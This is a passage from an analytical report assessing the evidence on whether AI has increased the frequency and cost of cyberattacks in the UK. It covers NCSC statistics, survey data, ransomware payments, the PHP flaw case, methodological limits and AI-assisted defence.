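Taken at face value, the figures show fewer of the most serious incidents than even the 89 recorded in the year to August 2024. That is hard to reconcile with what the agency had reported a few months earlier. In April 2026, The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne still put the rate at four nationally significant incidents a week and called it relatively steady. At that rate, the count from September would have passed 80 by late January. The NCSC may have changed its definition or reclassified some incidents afterwards, so the 61% fall is poor evidence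 that the danger declined.

The UK government's survey of businesses avoids this problem because it does not depend on victims contacting the agency. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the 2025/26 survey, about the same as the year before. Reports of ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Impersonation, which deepfakes should help most directly, fell from 17% in 2023 to 12%. Businesses can overlook attacks, and successful impersonations may be the hardest to notice, but the survey shows no general increase in frequency.

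Ransomware payments give a rough measure of intensity. ESET's H1 2026 report cites Chainalysis figures showing that a record low 28% of victims paid in 2025, while the median payment rose 368% to nearly $60,000. Payments totalled $820 million, 8% less than the implied 2024 total of about $890 million. Chainalysis expected the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million as it identified more payments, so the decline may disappear.

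Payments are only a small part of the cost. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press story, reports the NCSC's estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone caused more than $260 million in direct losses. Without a comparable estimate for earlier years, these figures don't show whether the problem is growing.

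### Faster discovery and faster exploitation

The NCSC's prediction about software flaws has the most support from events in late 2026. In October, researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.

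Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws. SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October.

A working attack appeared five days after the fix, which is fast, but the NCSC had already described this gap as a matter of days in May 2025. The case is clear evidence that AI helps people find important flaws, but not that AI helped anyone exploit them or that attackers moved faster than they would have two years earlier.

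Attackers also don't need new flaws, because they get a lot of use from old ones that nobody has fixed. In ESET's data on attempts to break into customers' networks from outside in H1 2026, guessing passwords was the most common method, at 38%. A flaw in the widely used program Log4j, known since 2021, accounted for 13%, and one in Apache Struts from 2017 for 8.5%. New flaws can also become popular quickly, as one from 2025 in the web software React had already reached 8.4%.

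The NCSC drew a similar conclusion in its November 2026 annual review. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), none of the uses of AI that the agency observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. That fits its 2025 forecast well, although the NCSC made both the forecast and the assessment. In TechBuzz Ireland's *AI is making cybercrime faster, not smarter*, ESET Ireland's spokesperson George Foley expresses much the same view, saying that "the grunt work is getting easier to industrialise".

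Horne nevertheless warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". The agency also made a new forecast that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the probability as "highly likely", while techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* gives it as "likely", a weaker term on the agency's scale. This forecast will be easier to judge than the one about frequency and intensity if investigators publish enough to show whether the malware queried a model.

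### Why a rise in attacks does not show that AI caused it

Measuring AI's effect on the number of attacks would require comparing how many happened with how many would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

How much AI has increased phishing depends on how many of the AI-written emails criminals would have written anyway. In its December article, ESET cites a finding that 32% of phishing emails in the first five months of 2025 contained a lot of text, which it treats as a sign that language models were used. Length is a weak sign, since people write long emails too. But even if AI did write 320 of every 1,000 phishing emails, the increase could be small or large. If criminals would have written 90% of those 320 themselves, AI added 32 emails to the 968 they would have sent anyway, an increase of about 3%. If they would have written only half, AI added 160 to 840, an increase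 of 19%.

A fall in attacks also doesn't show that AI had no effect, because better defences or arrests may have reduced attacks by more than AI increased them.

Attackers' own records would help because they could show whether a gang used an AI model, for which tasks, and how long those tasks took before. In H1 2026, somebody leaked internal chats, images of compromised systems and bitcoin addresses from Gentlemen, then the second most active gang renting out ransomware. ESET reports that the material shows extensive preparation inside victims' networks and tools shared among the gang's partners, but does not mention AI in its account of the leak. Records from one leak would still describe only one gang, and criminals may exaggerate to one another.

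AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, so Anthropic's misuse reports are much better evidence of AI use than emojis in a web page's code. But a developer sees only its own service, not open-weight models on other people's servers, and reports only the abuse it notices. These reports can establish that attackers use AI and roughly what for, but a growing number of cases may also mean that the developer has become better at finding them. Security companies' case reports have the same weakness. In its review of hacking groups between April and September 2026, ESET identified several that had used AI at various stages of their operations, but this does not show what difference AI made.

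Controlled comparisons are the best way to measure what AI adds to a particular task. RAND's experiment with and without AI tools is a good model, although the 2025 systems it tested are now well behind the best. A similar test for scams could compare how often people fall for AI-written and human-written messages with the same story and apparent sender. Such experiments can't show how many more people will attempt an attack once it becomes easier, so researchers would need to combine them with the other two kinds of evidence.

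### What AI does for defenders

More capable attackers don't necessarily mean more damage, because defenders use AI too. ESET's *Cybersecurity in an AI turbocharged era* dates the company's first experiment with AI to 1997, when it tried to detect viruses hidden in office documents. It also acknowledges that detection models get worse over time unless someone maintains them, that false alarms remain a problem, and that generative models invent things.

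AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents joint work with the NCSC on how newer models could help defenders make systems harder to attack and detect threats better. The UK government has begun to try this in a pilot called Project DROMOS, in which the NCSC used advanced models to search government code and found hundreds of potential flaws. Staff still have to confirm each flaw and fix it. The government is also spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to automate part of the country's defences.

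Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they can fix it before attackers learn of it. In the PHP case, researchers found the flaws and the developers had fixes ready within the month, but every website owner then had to install them. If AI finds many more flaws, organisations will have more fixes to install, and those that fall behind will have more known weaknesses. Defensive work could therefore make well-maintained systems safer but temporarily increase attacks on poorly maintained ones.

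In 2025 the NCSC expected this kind of divide, and in its 2026 review it again judged that well-resourced organisations would gain most from AI. ESET surveyed 4,400 decision-makers at small and medium-sized businesses. Forty percent of the businesses had no AI policy, and businesses that had already suffered an incident were more likely to have one.
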